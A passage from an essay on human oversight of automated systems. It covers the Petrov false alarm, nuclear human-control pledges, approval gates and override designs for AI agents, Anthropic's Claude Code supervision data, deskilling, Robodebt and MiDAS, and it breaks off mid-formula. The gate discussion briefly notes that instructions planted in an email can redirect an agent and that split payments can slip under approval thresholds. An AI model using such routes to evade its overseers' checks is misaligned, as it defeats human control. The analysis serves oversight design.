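The top line is the chance of an attack that sets off an alarm. The bottom line is the chance of an alarm from any cause. If the system detects 90% of real attacks, the results are as follows:

| Chance of an attack on a given night | Alarm is real, if false alarms come one night in 100 | Alarm is real, if false alarms come one night in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 90% |
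| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.009% | 0.9% |

The same siren could thus mean almost certain peace or probable war, and nobody could work out which row or column applied. Officers had no past attacks from which to calculate *a*, so they could only judge it from the political situation, which was bad. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that month, and NATO was preparing an exercise that Soviet leaders feared was cover for an invasion.

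The false-alarm rate was no easier to determine, because the Soviet Union had added the satellites to its warning system only that year. Even a full year without a false alarm would have proved little, since a system that raises one on one night in 200 has a 16% chance of raising none in a year. An average rate would also have been misleading that night, because the error depended on the position of the sun.

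Petrov could judge the alarm better because he had evidence from outside the system. In the middle case in the right-hand column, the chance of a real attack is 47%. Suppose that a real attack would start with five missiles or fewer one time in 20, but a false alarm would show so few one time in two. Seeing only five missiles then divides the odds of an attack by ten, and the chance falls to 8%. These figures are invented, and Petrov could have been wrong about American plans. But his reasoning gave him a check that did not depend on the faulty satellites, which he could not have got by studying the same screen for longer.

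The Soviet Union seems to have drawn a similar lesson. The next year it apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit as a backup, so that at least one of the two viewing angles would always be free of reflections.

AI makes outside evidence more important. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people do not normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they cannot be certain that its assessment of an attack is correct.

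### What nuclear states have promised

Most nuclear-armed states now agree that people should control launch decisions, but their wording differs in ways that would matter in a false alarm like the one Petrov faced. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet from the Arms Control Association, an American campaign group. The US government kept both "informing" and "executing" when it restated its policy in May 2026. In November 2024, by contrast, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control only over "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

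Under the broader wording, a person should arguably be involved in both assessing the warning and ordering the launch. The narrower wording would allow a machine to assess the warning alone and a president to order a launch based on that assessment.

Russia reported in 2026 that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. But in 2024 it opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. China's government wrote in 2025 that people must take "ultimate responsibility" and keep all relevant weapons under human control. India and Pakistan have made similar statements. The fact sheet lists no such statements from Israel or North Korea.

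States have been less willing to commit to specific measures. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It urged nuclear states to publish policies under which command systems that include AI would stay under human control and would "not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons" (quoted in Kimball, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, 2026). The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution, although most had endorsed its central principle. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

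On 20 November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). A day earlier, Trump, Xi and President Putin had announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their joint statement contained no steps for managing those risks (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

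Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that governments have fairly easily disavowed machines that launch missiles on their own, but have not formally committed to renouncing them. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, wants such a commitment and a physical barrier between warning software and launch authority, so that nothing the software produced could start a launch. Kimball considers a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, because leaders under stress may show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. They may also have to choose from responses that software drew up.

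### How to build a gate

Engineers face a smaller version of this problem with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks using tools such as databases, email and payment systems. Suppose an agent maintains an online shop's software and is about to delete old customer records. The shop could instruct the agent to ask a manager first, but the agent could still delete them without asking.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) therefore distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review. In an advisory review, a person can record a rejection, but the program can still act. An effective gate checks the reviewer's decision at the point where the action runs, so a rejection stops it. In the shop, the database should reject any deletion that lacks a valid approval, and the agent should have no password that bypasses this check. Engineers can test the gate by refusing a harmless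 deletion and checking whether it happens anyway.

Designers have to choose what triggers a request for approval. Requiring approval for certain kinds of action, such as any permanent deletion, is safer than relying on the agent to report its own doubts. A threshold reduces the number of requests but doesn't limit the combined effect of many smaller actions. If payments above $10,000 need approval, an agent can still send 20 payments of $9,000 without it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists limiting such accumulated effects among the main unsolved problems.

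If an agent builds a good track record, approval might be required for fewer of its actions over time. Jarmak would widen an agent's authority step by step within one class of action, without counting evidence from another class. A thousand successful edits to the shop's web pages would not give the agent authority to delete records. Jarmak would also always require approval for certain actions, regardless of the agent's track record.

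The reviewer should see the exact action, with evidence from a source other than the agent. If the agent has confused real customers with test accounts, its summary will repeat the mistake. A separate database query would show how many records the command matches and when those customers last bought something. Outsiders can also mislead an agent by planting instructions in an email it reads. A reviewer who sees only the agent's request may not notice that it came from the email.

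An approver needs the authority to permit the action and enough knowledge to judge it. The employee who gave the agent its task may have neither. Surapani and colleagues note that a user may ask for something the organisation's policy forbids.

For the most serious actions, designers can require two people to approve. If each independently catches 60% of harmful actions, together they will catch 84%. But if both read the same faulty summary, they will tend to miss the same harmful actions, and a second approver who sees the first one's signature may catch almost nothing the first missed. Two approvers also refuse more good actions. If each wrongly refuses 5%, the pair could refuse nearly 10%.

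The designers must also decide what happens if nobody answers. In the shop, the system should treat no answer as a refusal, because old customer records can safely stay where they are for another week.

An approval should cover one particular action. Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should check each use of a tool at the moment of use, rather than grant broad trust at the start. In their proposal, the check considers the operation, its target and details, what the person delegated, and the time. A change in any of these should therefore require fresh approval. Suppose that one morning a manager approves a command to delete all accounts inactive for two years, and it matches 300 accounts. By the afternoon, a faulty update has erased the dates of recent purchases, and the same command matches 40,000. The morning's approval should no longer count, because the command would now have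 a different effect.

### When a gate pays

Gates take up staff time and hold up useful work. Leaving aside cases where the law requires a person's involvement, an organisation can compare the average loss that a gate prevents with what it costs. A gate pays when

*p*·*c*·*L* > *h* + (1 − *p*)·*w*·*D*.

Here *p* is the chance that a proposed action is harmful, *c* is the catch rate (the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops), and *L* is the loss from a harmful action that goes ahead. The burden of carrying out a review is *h*, the share of harmless actions that the reviewer wrongly refuses is *w*, and the loss from each such refusal is *D*.

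Suppose one deletion in 10,000 would be a disaster costing $1 million, a human review costs $20, and reviewers never refuse a harmless deletion. Without review, the average loss is $100 per deletion. Reviewers who catch 90% of the disasters prevent an average of $90 in losses per deletion, which justifies the $20 cost, but those who catch only 10% prevent just $10. Review breaks even when reviewers catch 20% of the disasters, and experiments are needed to find out whether real reviewers catch that many.

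Even a low rate of wrongful refusals can change the result. If reviewers refuse 1% of harmless deletions and each refusal costs $2,000, the average review costs about $20 more, and the share of disasters they must catch to break even doubles to 40%. If they refuse 5%, the average review costs about $120, and requiring approval loses money even if they catch every disaster.

By the same formula, the benefits agency should not require human approval for every claim. In the sample of 1,000 files described earlier, mistakes cost households 1,800 euros, or 1.80 euros per claim. If staff time costs 30 euros an hour, a ten-minute check costs 5 euros, which is more than even a perfect reviewer would save on average. But wrongful refusals accounted for 1,500 of those 1,800 euros. If the program refuses one claim in ten, the average loss per refusal is 15 euros. Requiring approval only for refusals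 would save more than it cost if caseworkers caught more than a third of the wrongful ones and did not block many correct ones.

For rare high-stakes decisions, nobody knows *p*, the probability that an action is harmful. Supporters of approval gates can reply that a rough estimate is enough when the potential loss is huge. If a harmful action would cost $1 billion, a $20 review is worth paying for even if it catches only 10% of harmful actions, as long as more than one action in five million is harmful and wrongful refusals cost little. The formula also treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $100, but a firm that would go bankrupt if it lost $1 million has good reason to pay more than $100 for protection.

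This reasoning can easily justify too many approval requirements, since almost any action might conceivably lead to an enormous loss. Reviewers have limited time and attention, so requiring approval for one kind of action may cause them to miss more errors in others. An organisation therefore has to choose its approval requirements together, even if each would be worthwhile on its own.

Making the action reversible may also be cheaper. If the shop keeps a copy of deleted records for 30 days, a mistaken deletion might cost $5,000 instead of $1 million. The average loss per deletion would then be 50 cents, so a $20 review would not be worthwhile. This works only if the agent cannot damage the copy as well. Jarmak discusses an incident in which the same failure could reach both a database and its recovery data.

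### When the delay does the harm

The main objection to approval gates is that waiting can cause harm. Soviet radars might have given the country's leaders 15 minutes to respond to an attack, and the satellites were supposed to extend this to about 30. Petrov knew that every second he spent thinking reduced the time the leaders had left, but no rule specified how long he could take. Similarly, a bank that holds large transfers for approval may cause a customer to lose a house.

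In the formula, harm from delay adds to the cost of every action, including harmless ones. If waiting for a manager costs the shop $100 per deletion, a gate with a 90% catch rate is no longer worthwhile, because it averts $90 at a total cost of $120.

Supporters reply that organisations can decide in advance what happens during the wait and when it ends. A system can take a reversible step immediately and hold back only the irreversible one. American bomber crews took a reversible step in 1980 when they started their engines on a false alarm. A bank can freeze a suspicious payment within a second and leave an official to decide whether to close the account. If the official doesn't answer within a set time, the request can pass to a deputy, and if the deputy doesn't answer either, the system can apply a default.

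These arrangements reduce the harm from delay, but they leave some requests to a default rule instead of a person. Suppose the shop's managers fail to answer 30% of requests in time. If unanswered deletions go ahead, the catch rate falls from 90% to 63%. If the system refuses them, the catch rate rises to 93%, but the system also blocks 30% of harmless deletions. If each blocked harmless deletion costs $50, the average cost is about $15 per request, and the gate still saves money if delays cost little. At $2,000 each, the average is about $600 per request, and the gate costs more than it saves.

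Neither default is safe after a missile warning, because a missed attack and a mistaken launch would both be disasters. The best remedy is to give the people who must approve a launch more time. A state that plans to fire only after confirming an attack can wait for a second source of evidence, as Dvorkin believes the Soviet leadership would have done. Kimball wants all nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt counterattack. To do so safely, they would need weapons that can survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines.

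## The case for letting systems act while people can override them

A shop that cannot wait for a manager's approval can let its AI agent act at once and give people the power to stop, change or undo what it does. Supporters of this arrangement think approval gates waste human judgement. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 small steps to rebuild the shop's payment page. If a manager takes 15 seconds to approve each step, the approvals take more than four hours, and nearly all of them concern harmless steps. The manager also sees the work one step at a time, although the worst mistake may be in the overall plan. If the agent has misunderstood which page to rebuild, each edit can still look sensible. A manager who instead checks the half-built page now and then, and steps in when something looks odd, may notice the mistake much sooner.

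Caseworkers at the benefits agency would likewise do more good by looking into one claim that does not fit the rules than by confirming 50 that do, provided they can recognise the unusual claim.

### The broken leg

The best-known example is Meehl's broken leg. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a regular filmgoer will go to the cinema tonight, but he has a broken leg. No sensible person who knew this would stick to the formula. Its designer could hardly have prepared for the injury, because too few past cases would have involved a broken leg, and countless other rare events could also keep someone at home. An observer can use ordinary knowledge, without data on past cases, to see that a broken leg will probably keep him in.

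The example is persuasive because the fact is easy to check and its effect is almost certain. Most reasons for overriding a machine are weaker, such as a caseworker's feeling that an applicant sounds evasive. Meehl's proposal to count how often such judgements prove right therefore needs to set a minimum success rate.

Let *q* be the share of overridden decisions that really were wrong. Let *G* be the gain from correcting a wrong decision and *C* the loss from spoiling a right one. Overrides do more good than harm when *qG* > (1 − *q*)*C*, which means

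*q* > *C* / (*G* + *C*).

If correcting a wrong decision does as much good as reversing a right one does harm, overriding is worthwhile only when more than half of the overridden decisions were wrong. That is hard to achieve when the machine is usually right. At the benefits agency, 2% of decisions are wrong, so there are 49 right decisions for every wrong one. Whatever prompts a caseworker to override must therefore be more than 49 times as common among wrong decisions as among right ones. Proof that the program has confused two people with the same name would easily meet this standard, but a vague unease about a file probably would not. The threshold is lower if correcting a mistake matters more than avoiding a new one. If a wrongful refusal costs a household 300 euros and a wrongful payment costs the agency 100, overriding refusals is worthwhile as long as more than a quarter of the overridden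 refusals were wrong.

The agency can estimate *q* by having auditors decide a random sample of overridden files afresh. In other settings, the override may prevent anyone from checking whether it was right. For example, if a bail judge jails someone whom a risk score favoured releasing, nobody can observe how that person would have behaved if released.

### Four kinds of override

People can override a system while it runs, before its decision takes effect, or afterwards. Each kind of override works only if somebody notices the error, has time to act, can still prevent or reverse the effect, and has the authority to do so without being penalized for it.

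| Kind of override | Who must notice the error | Time to act | What it can prevent or reverse | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop control | An operator watching the system | Often seconds or minutes | Further harm, but not harm already done | To stop the system at once, without blame for a false alarm |
| Veto window | A reviewer who opens the case before the deadline | A fixed period | The whole decision | To block the decision or extend the deadline |
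| Correction by staff | An official who meets the case later | Days or months | Payments and records, but not every consequence | To change the result without a penalty for slower work |
| Appeal | The person affected, who must know of the decision and the reasons for it | Until the deadline for appeals | The same as a correction by staff | For the appeal body, to replace the decision; for the claimant, to appeal without risking other benefits |

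A stop control limits the damage from a fault. If a program starts sending 50 duplicate payments a minute, and an operator takes ten minutes to notice and two more to find the switch, the program will have sent 600 of them. Stopping can also be dangerous. A car that stops dead in the fast lane may cause a crash, and an agent that halts while moving customer records may leave them split between two databases. Engineers therefore have to design a safe state for the system to stop in.

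A veto window is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts unless a person objects in time. Suppose the benefits agency holds every refusal for a week before it takes effect. If the program refuses one claim in ten, there will be about 1,900 refusals each week. If caseworkers have time to read 200 of them, chosen at random, they will prevent at most about a tenth of the wrongful ones, and the rest will take effect unread. The window will protect very few people unless the agency can pick out the doubtful refusals for review.

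Whether staff correct a program's decisions depends heavily on how managers treat corrections. If an official must write a page to justify overriding the program but can accept its decision in one click, accepting is easier even when the decision looks wrong. Ranking staff by the number of files they close each day also pushes them to accept the program's decisions.

Appeals can bring in facts that the program and the caseworker lack, because the claimant is often the only person who knows about the broken leg. Some laws give people a right to contest automated decisions, but many of those affected never use it. By the earlier figures, the agency wrongly refuses 5,000 households a year. If 40% of them appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, 1,600 households get their money and 3,400 do not. Even those that succeed may have fallen behind on rent while they waited, and a late payment does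 not undo an eviction. Appeals can achieve more if officials record the reason for each reversal. Several reversals for the same reason may reveal a faulty rule, and the agency can then reopen every case the rule affected, including those of people who never complained.

### How people supervise coding agents

Programmers who use AI agents can often choose whether to approve actions beforehand or let the agent act and override it when needed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the largest body of evidence on what they choose. It covers Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software, and agents that other firms built on Anthropic's models.

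By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can have it approve everything automatically. Those with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had risen to more than 40%. Users can also interrupt the agent during a turn, which lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Users with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Anthropic concludes that people gradually stop checking each step and start watching for trouble.

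This fits the case for overrides, but other explanations are possible. Experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more human input. Some may be changing a default they never liked. People who were unhappy with the agent may also have given up long before their 750th session. Interruptions could also have risen per turn but fallen per action. If a new user's turn contains five actions and an experienced user's contains 15, interruptions would have fallen from 1 per 100 actions to 0.6. The Decoder, a technology news site, was also sceptical, and reported that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

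The number of interruptions is also a poor measure of how many mistakes people catch. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally. Anthropic did not measure how many harmful actions users stopped or missed. Among the company's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. How often a good supervisor intervenes may therefore depend on the agent and the task.

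Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) made by agents that other firms built. An AI model classified each call, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, requiring approval only for irreversible actions would interrupt a 1,000-step task eight times and take two minutes of the manager's time instead of four hours. This supports requiring approval for the few irreversible actions and relying on overrides for the rest.

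The 0.8% figure may not hold for other kinds of work. Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where people can test the result and restore an earlier version. Anthropic also had to judge each action separately, so it could not see whether a series of reversible steps led to an irreversible result. Some of the actions were probably tests rather than real work.

People were less involved in harder tasks. Some human involvement was apparent in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifying model sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Claude Code partly made up for the lower involvement by asking for clarification, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions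 alert the user to a possible problem only if the agent has recognised it. Anthropic concedes that the agent may ask needlessly or fail to stop at the right moment.

Anthropic argues on this basis that regulators should ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene, rather than require a person to approve every action. The company sells the agent and would gain from lighter rules. Its data are good evidence that experienced programmers prefer to supervise this way, but do not show that this is as safe as approving each action.

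### What the developer lets the user do

A user can override an agent only in ways its developer has provided. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* therefore treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. A developer could build the same agent, with the same model and tools, at any of five levels:

| Level | User's role | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plan and direct the work, calling on the agent for help |
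| 2 | Collaborator | Share the work, edit what the agent produces and take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Give feedback, pause the agent and ask for changes, but not take over directly |
| 4 | Approver | Supply passwords, resolve obstacles and approve consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | Read the activity log and switch the agent off |

If an agent writing a report starts inventing references, at level 2 the user can take over and finish the section. At level 3, the user can pause the agent and tell it to fix the references. At level 5, the user must either accept the report or shut the agent down and lose the work in progress. A company that promises customers they can "always override" its agent might mean any of these.

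The framework allows level 5 in a few situations. One is a closed test environment, where mistakes cannot affect the outside world. Another is work so complex that users would introduce errors the agent would have avoided. Developers would have to show that human intervention makes the results worse, which is Meehl's test applied to software agents.

The framework proposes certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, so that outsiders can check a developer's claims. An independent body would run the agent on a set of tasks without help. If the agent fell short of a required success rate, testers would add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it reached that rate. The help it needed would indicate its level. A new tool or working environment would require a new certificate, because either could change how the agent involves its user.

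### Losing the skill to step in

Overriding a system well takes skill and attention, and supervising it may erode both. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, wrote the classic account of this problem. An operator who takes over from an automatic system must steady the process and work out what went wrong. Experienced operators bring the plant smoothly to its new setting with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot, and the output swings above and below the target. Physical skills and the ability to recall how the plant behaves both fade without use. Someone who has spent years watching a machine may therefore have become inexperienced again by the time it fails. Failures also tend to happen in unusual conditions, when taking over requires more skill.

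Attention fails much faster. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. By January 2026, one Claude Code turn in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes, although the typical turn took about 45 seconds. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that users averaged 20 hours a week with the tool, which is a long time to stay alert for a rare mistake.

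The more of a job a machine does, the better the results while it works and the worse they are when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. Their evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Within each experiment, they ranked the systems from least to most automated and tested whether performance followed the same order. A correlation of +1 would mean that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 that it always went with worse.

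The average correlation between the degree of automation and performance was +0.51 for routine work, but −0.34 when the automation broke down and people had to do the job by hand. People also tended to know less about what was happening as automation increased (−0.29). The trade-off was much sharper when the more automated system chose the action as well as analysing the information. The correlations were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown, though this comparison drew on at most six experiments. This is probably because people who choose an action themselves have to keep track of the situation.

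These correlations indicate how consistently performance rose or fell, but not by how much. Most participants were students doing laboratory tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning looked for the effect among professional operators in a full nuclear power plant simulator and did not find it (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2019). By their measure, operators with more automated procedures even understood the situation better. Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment simulated a faulty valve in the plant while the automated procedures kept working. It therefore tested whether automation helps people handle a plant fault, not how they cope when the automation itself is at fault. The operators' own ratings also suggested that they felt less in touch with the process at higher levels of automation. Even so, Wickens and colleagues concede that it is still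 unclear how far the effect applies to complex systems in real workplaces.

Some evidence from real work comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who regularly used such software performed without it. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of examinations without AI afterwards, according to a summary by HMP Global Learning Network, a publisher of medical education. The 95% confidence interval for this 6-point fall is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

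Fortune (2025) reported that Romańczyk suspected the doctors had come to rely too much on AI. But the study was observational, so something else may have changed along with the software. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution for this reason in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). A medical journal's editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, took a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring sign that doctors who use the software keep learning.

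Even a real loss of skill would not by itself make the software harmful. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 35% of examinations with AI and only 22.4% of those without it. If they have AI for 95% of their patients, the overall rate is about 34%, well above the original 28.4%. The loss matters more for oversight, because the hospital relies on these doctors to notice when the software misses something. The study measured how well they worked alone, which only indirectly indicates how well they would catch the software's misses.

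### Keeping people able to take over

Supporters of overrides reply that organisations can schedule practice. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator if that is impractical. The benefits agency can combine practice with its monthly audit. If ten caseworkers share the 1,000 random files and decide them without seeing the program's answers, each gets nearly 17 hours of practice a month, and the agency gets its error rate from the same work. In a hospital, patients may get a worse examination when doctors practise without AI, so doctors could practise on recorded examinations instead. Simulators can include only the faults their designers have thought of, and people may be needed most for the others.

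Organisations can also divide the work so that people keep a real part of it. In 2018, New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which covers people injured in accidents, planned to do this with its roughly two million claims a year. Software would accept straightforward claims, such as a cut that needed stitches, and pass the rest to staff, but it could not refuse any. Staff would keep practising on the difficult claims, and nobody would have to check the software for wrongful refusals.

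A stricter reply is that nobody should rely on an automated tool for high-stakes decisions until it makes considerably fewer errors than a skilled person. On this view, the most dangerous systems are good enough for people to trust but not good enough to run unsupervised. Suppose a program is wrong in 5% of cases and its wary supervisors catch 80% of the mistakes, so that 1% of the final decisions are wrong. Its developers then cut the error rate to 1%, but the supervisors relax and catch only 10% of the mistakes, so 0.9% of the final decisions are wrong. The program makes a fifth as many errors, but the final decisions are hardly better. If the developers cut the error rate to 0.1%, only 0.1% of the final decisions will be wrong even if the supervisors catch nothing.

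Until a tool meets that standard, an organisation could use it only for the parts of a decision where it already does. A plainly imperfect tool may also be acceptable if it adds information that people lack, because people are less likely to stop thinking for themselves when they can see the tool's flaws, although this safeguard weakens as the tool improves.

A hospital can test software against this standard over thousands of examinations, but a missile warning centre cannot.

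## The case for overseeing the institution instead of each decision

Approval gates and overrides both depend on a person reviewing decisions one at a time. Supporters of institutional review think that adding a human reviewer to a flawed system can make things worse. Suppose the benefits agency's program contains an unlawful rule, and a caseworker signs every refusal. The caseworker did not write the rule, cannot change it, and has ten minutes for each file. The refusals are still unlawful, but the agency can now tell critics that a human makes every decision. If there is a scandal, it can discipline the caseworker. Supporters would therefore scrutinise the choice to automate and the organisation that runs the system.

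### What 41 policies ask of reviewers

The fullest version of this argument comes from Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Green reviewed 41 laws, bills, official guidelines, court rulings and manuals that describe how people should oversee such algorithms. They take three approaches:

- Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The best known is the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to such decisions when the effects are significant.
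- Fourteen emphasise human discretion. For example, the developer of one criminal risk score encourages staff to override it when their professional judgement differs.
- Seven require "meaningful" human input, to rule out officials who merely rubber-stamp the result.

Green thinks none of these protects people reliably. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by adding an official who clicks "approve". With many of the most disputed systems, such as bail scores, a person already makes the final decision. Some of these laws also let people request human review afterwards, but such review has the same weaknesses as other appeals.

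As for discretion, Green cites studies in which people often followed bad advice from algorithms and rejected good advice. The policies that require meaningful input don't define it, but they suggest that reviewers should understand how the system works, be free to disagree with it, and weigh all the evidence themselves. Reviewers in most high-stakes settings are already free to disagree. Explanations of an algorithm's output can increase people's trust in it even when the output is wrong, and automation bias persists after training.

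Green also finds a contradiction in what governments want. They adopt algorithms to make decisions consistent, then add people to make those decisions flexible. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, and upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed it without the score. But judges have no reason to consult a score that may not change any sentence, and if it may change one, the court should have asked whether the score was good enough to do so.

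An agency should not assume that its reviewers can override an algorithm's errors until it has checked. This is easier to defend than the general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, which the evidence does not quite support. Green mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screen reports of child neglect overrode many of their tool's errors.

### Who takes the blame

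Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a human operator can take the blame for a failure even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Green sees this pattern in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The companies that produced the system and the police chief all blamed the officers. The chief called the investigation sloppy and said facial recognition had not failed, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline.

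The officers could still have investigated properly, and Green does not think operators should escape all responsibility. But the chief and the vendors put an unreliable tool into use, and disciplining a detective would not make its matches more accurate.

### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. The system took a person's income from tax records, divided it evenly across fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. People had to explain any discrepancy, and those who didn't received a debt.

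Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses the job, and truthfully reports no income during 13 fortnights on benefits. Their income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so the system would calculate A$13,000 of undeclared income. The Federal Court of Australia pointed out in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that it should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials that many people on benefits do not earn a steady wage.

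Tax and welfare records were already compared before Robodebt. But under Robodebt, recipients had to verify the data and report back to the department, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*. A legal centre told the parliamentary inquiry that the aim was to save money by transferring the cost of administration.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Every debt that relied on averaging alone was unlawful. Some of these people may have been overpaid, but averaging could not establish this. One minister publicly defended the accuracy of the debts with statistics "which he knew could not be right", according to a Royal Commission report quoted by the Goulburn Post.

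A caseworker who checked each debt against the averaging rule would have confirmed the debt, because the error was in the rule itself. When people appealed, an independent tribunal rejected averaging in numerous cases, but officials kept applying it to everyone else. Officials also had legal advice that averaging was unlawful, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

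The government announced in November 2019 that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone. A class action began the same month, and in 2020 the government agreed to cancel the debts. In June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) reports that the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. That is over three times what it collected.

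### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013, partly to detect and punish fraud. Under state law, fraud requires both an overpayment and an intentional falsehood or omission. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes how the system worked:

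1. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with the weeks in which people had claimed benefits. If an employer gave only a total for the quarter, it spread the amount evenly over 13 weeks, much as Robodebt did.
2. If the records seemed to conflict, it issued a questionnaire, sometimes years after the person's benefits had ended.
3. It recorded a finding of fraud against anyone who failed to answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post. It did the same to people who chose the answer "I needed the money", even if they denied giving false information.
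4. It demanded repayment with a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. If people did not pay, the agency could take their tax refunds and part of their wages.

MiDAS could not determine whether anyone had intended to deceive. After one claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, did not answer a questionnaire, the agency demanded $7,095 plus a $28,380 penalty. It reversed its fraud finding in 2017.

Staff handled parts of many cases, but they used the same decision trees as the computer to decide whether there had been fraud. Staff had been reluctant to find people guilty of fraud and thought it too punitive. In hindsight, their reluctance was a useful safeguard, but a contractor had recommended automation partly to change that culture at the agency.

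The state's records list 67,740 people whose fraud cases involved MiDAS. Claimants sued in April 2015, and the agency turned off automatic fraud decisions that August. It later agreed in a settlement to review past cases. The Associated Press (2017) reported that, in an early count, 93% of 22,427 automated findings were wrong.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final figures. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings made by computer alone and 44% of another 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. The second rate may be lower because investigators stopped some false accusations, or because they received a different mix of cases. Either way, involving an investigator did not prevent thousands of findings that the agency later reversed.

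These percentages refer to fraud. Most of the people whose findings the agency reversed had been overpaid but had not intended to cheat. In an interim count, only 5% of the reversals involved no overpayment, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). An audit that checked only for overpayment would therefore have made MiDAS look fairly accurate.

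### Ten random files

A very small sampling audit would have exposed MiDAS in its first month. Suppose the agency had drawn ten of the computer's fraud findings at random and had investigators interview the claimants and their employers. Suppose it had also decided in advance to suspend the program if three or more of the ten were wrong. If *p* is the error rate, the chance of finding exactly *k* wrong files among ten is

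*C*(10, *k*) · *p^k* · (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*),

where *C*(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* files from ten. Adding up the results for three or more gives the chance of suspension:

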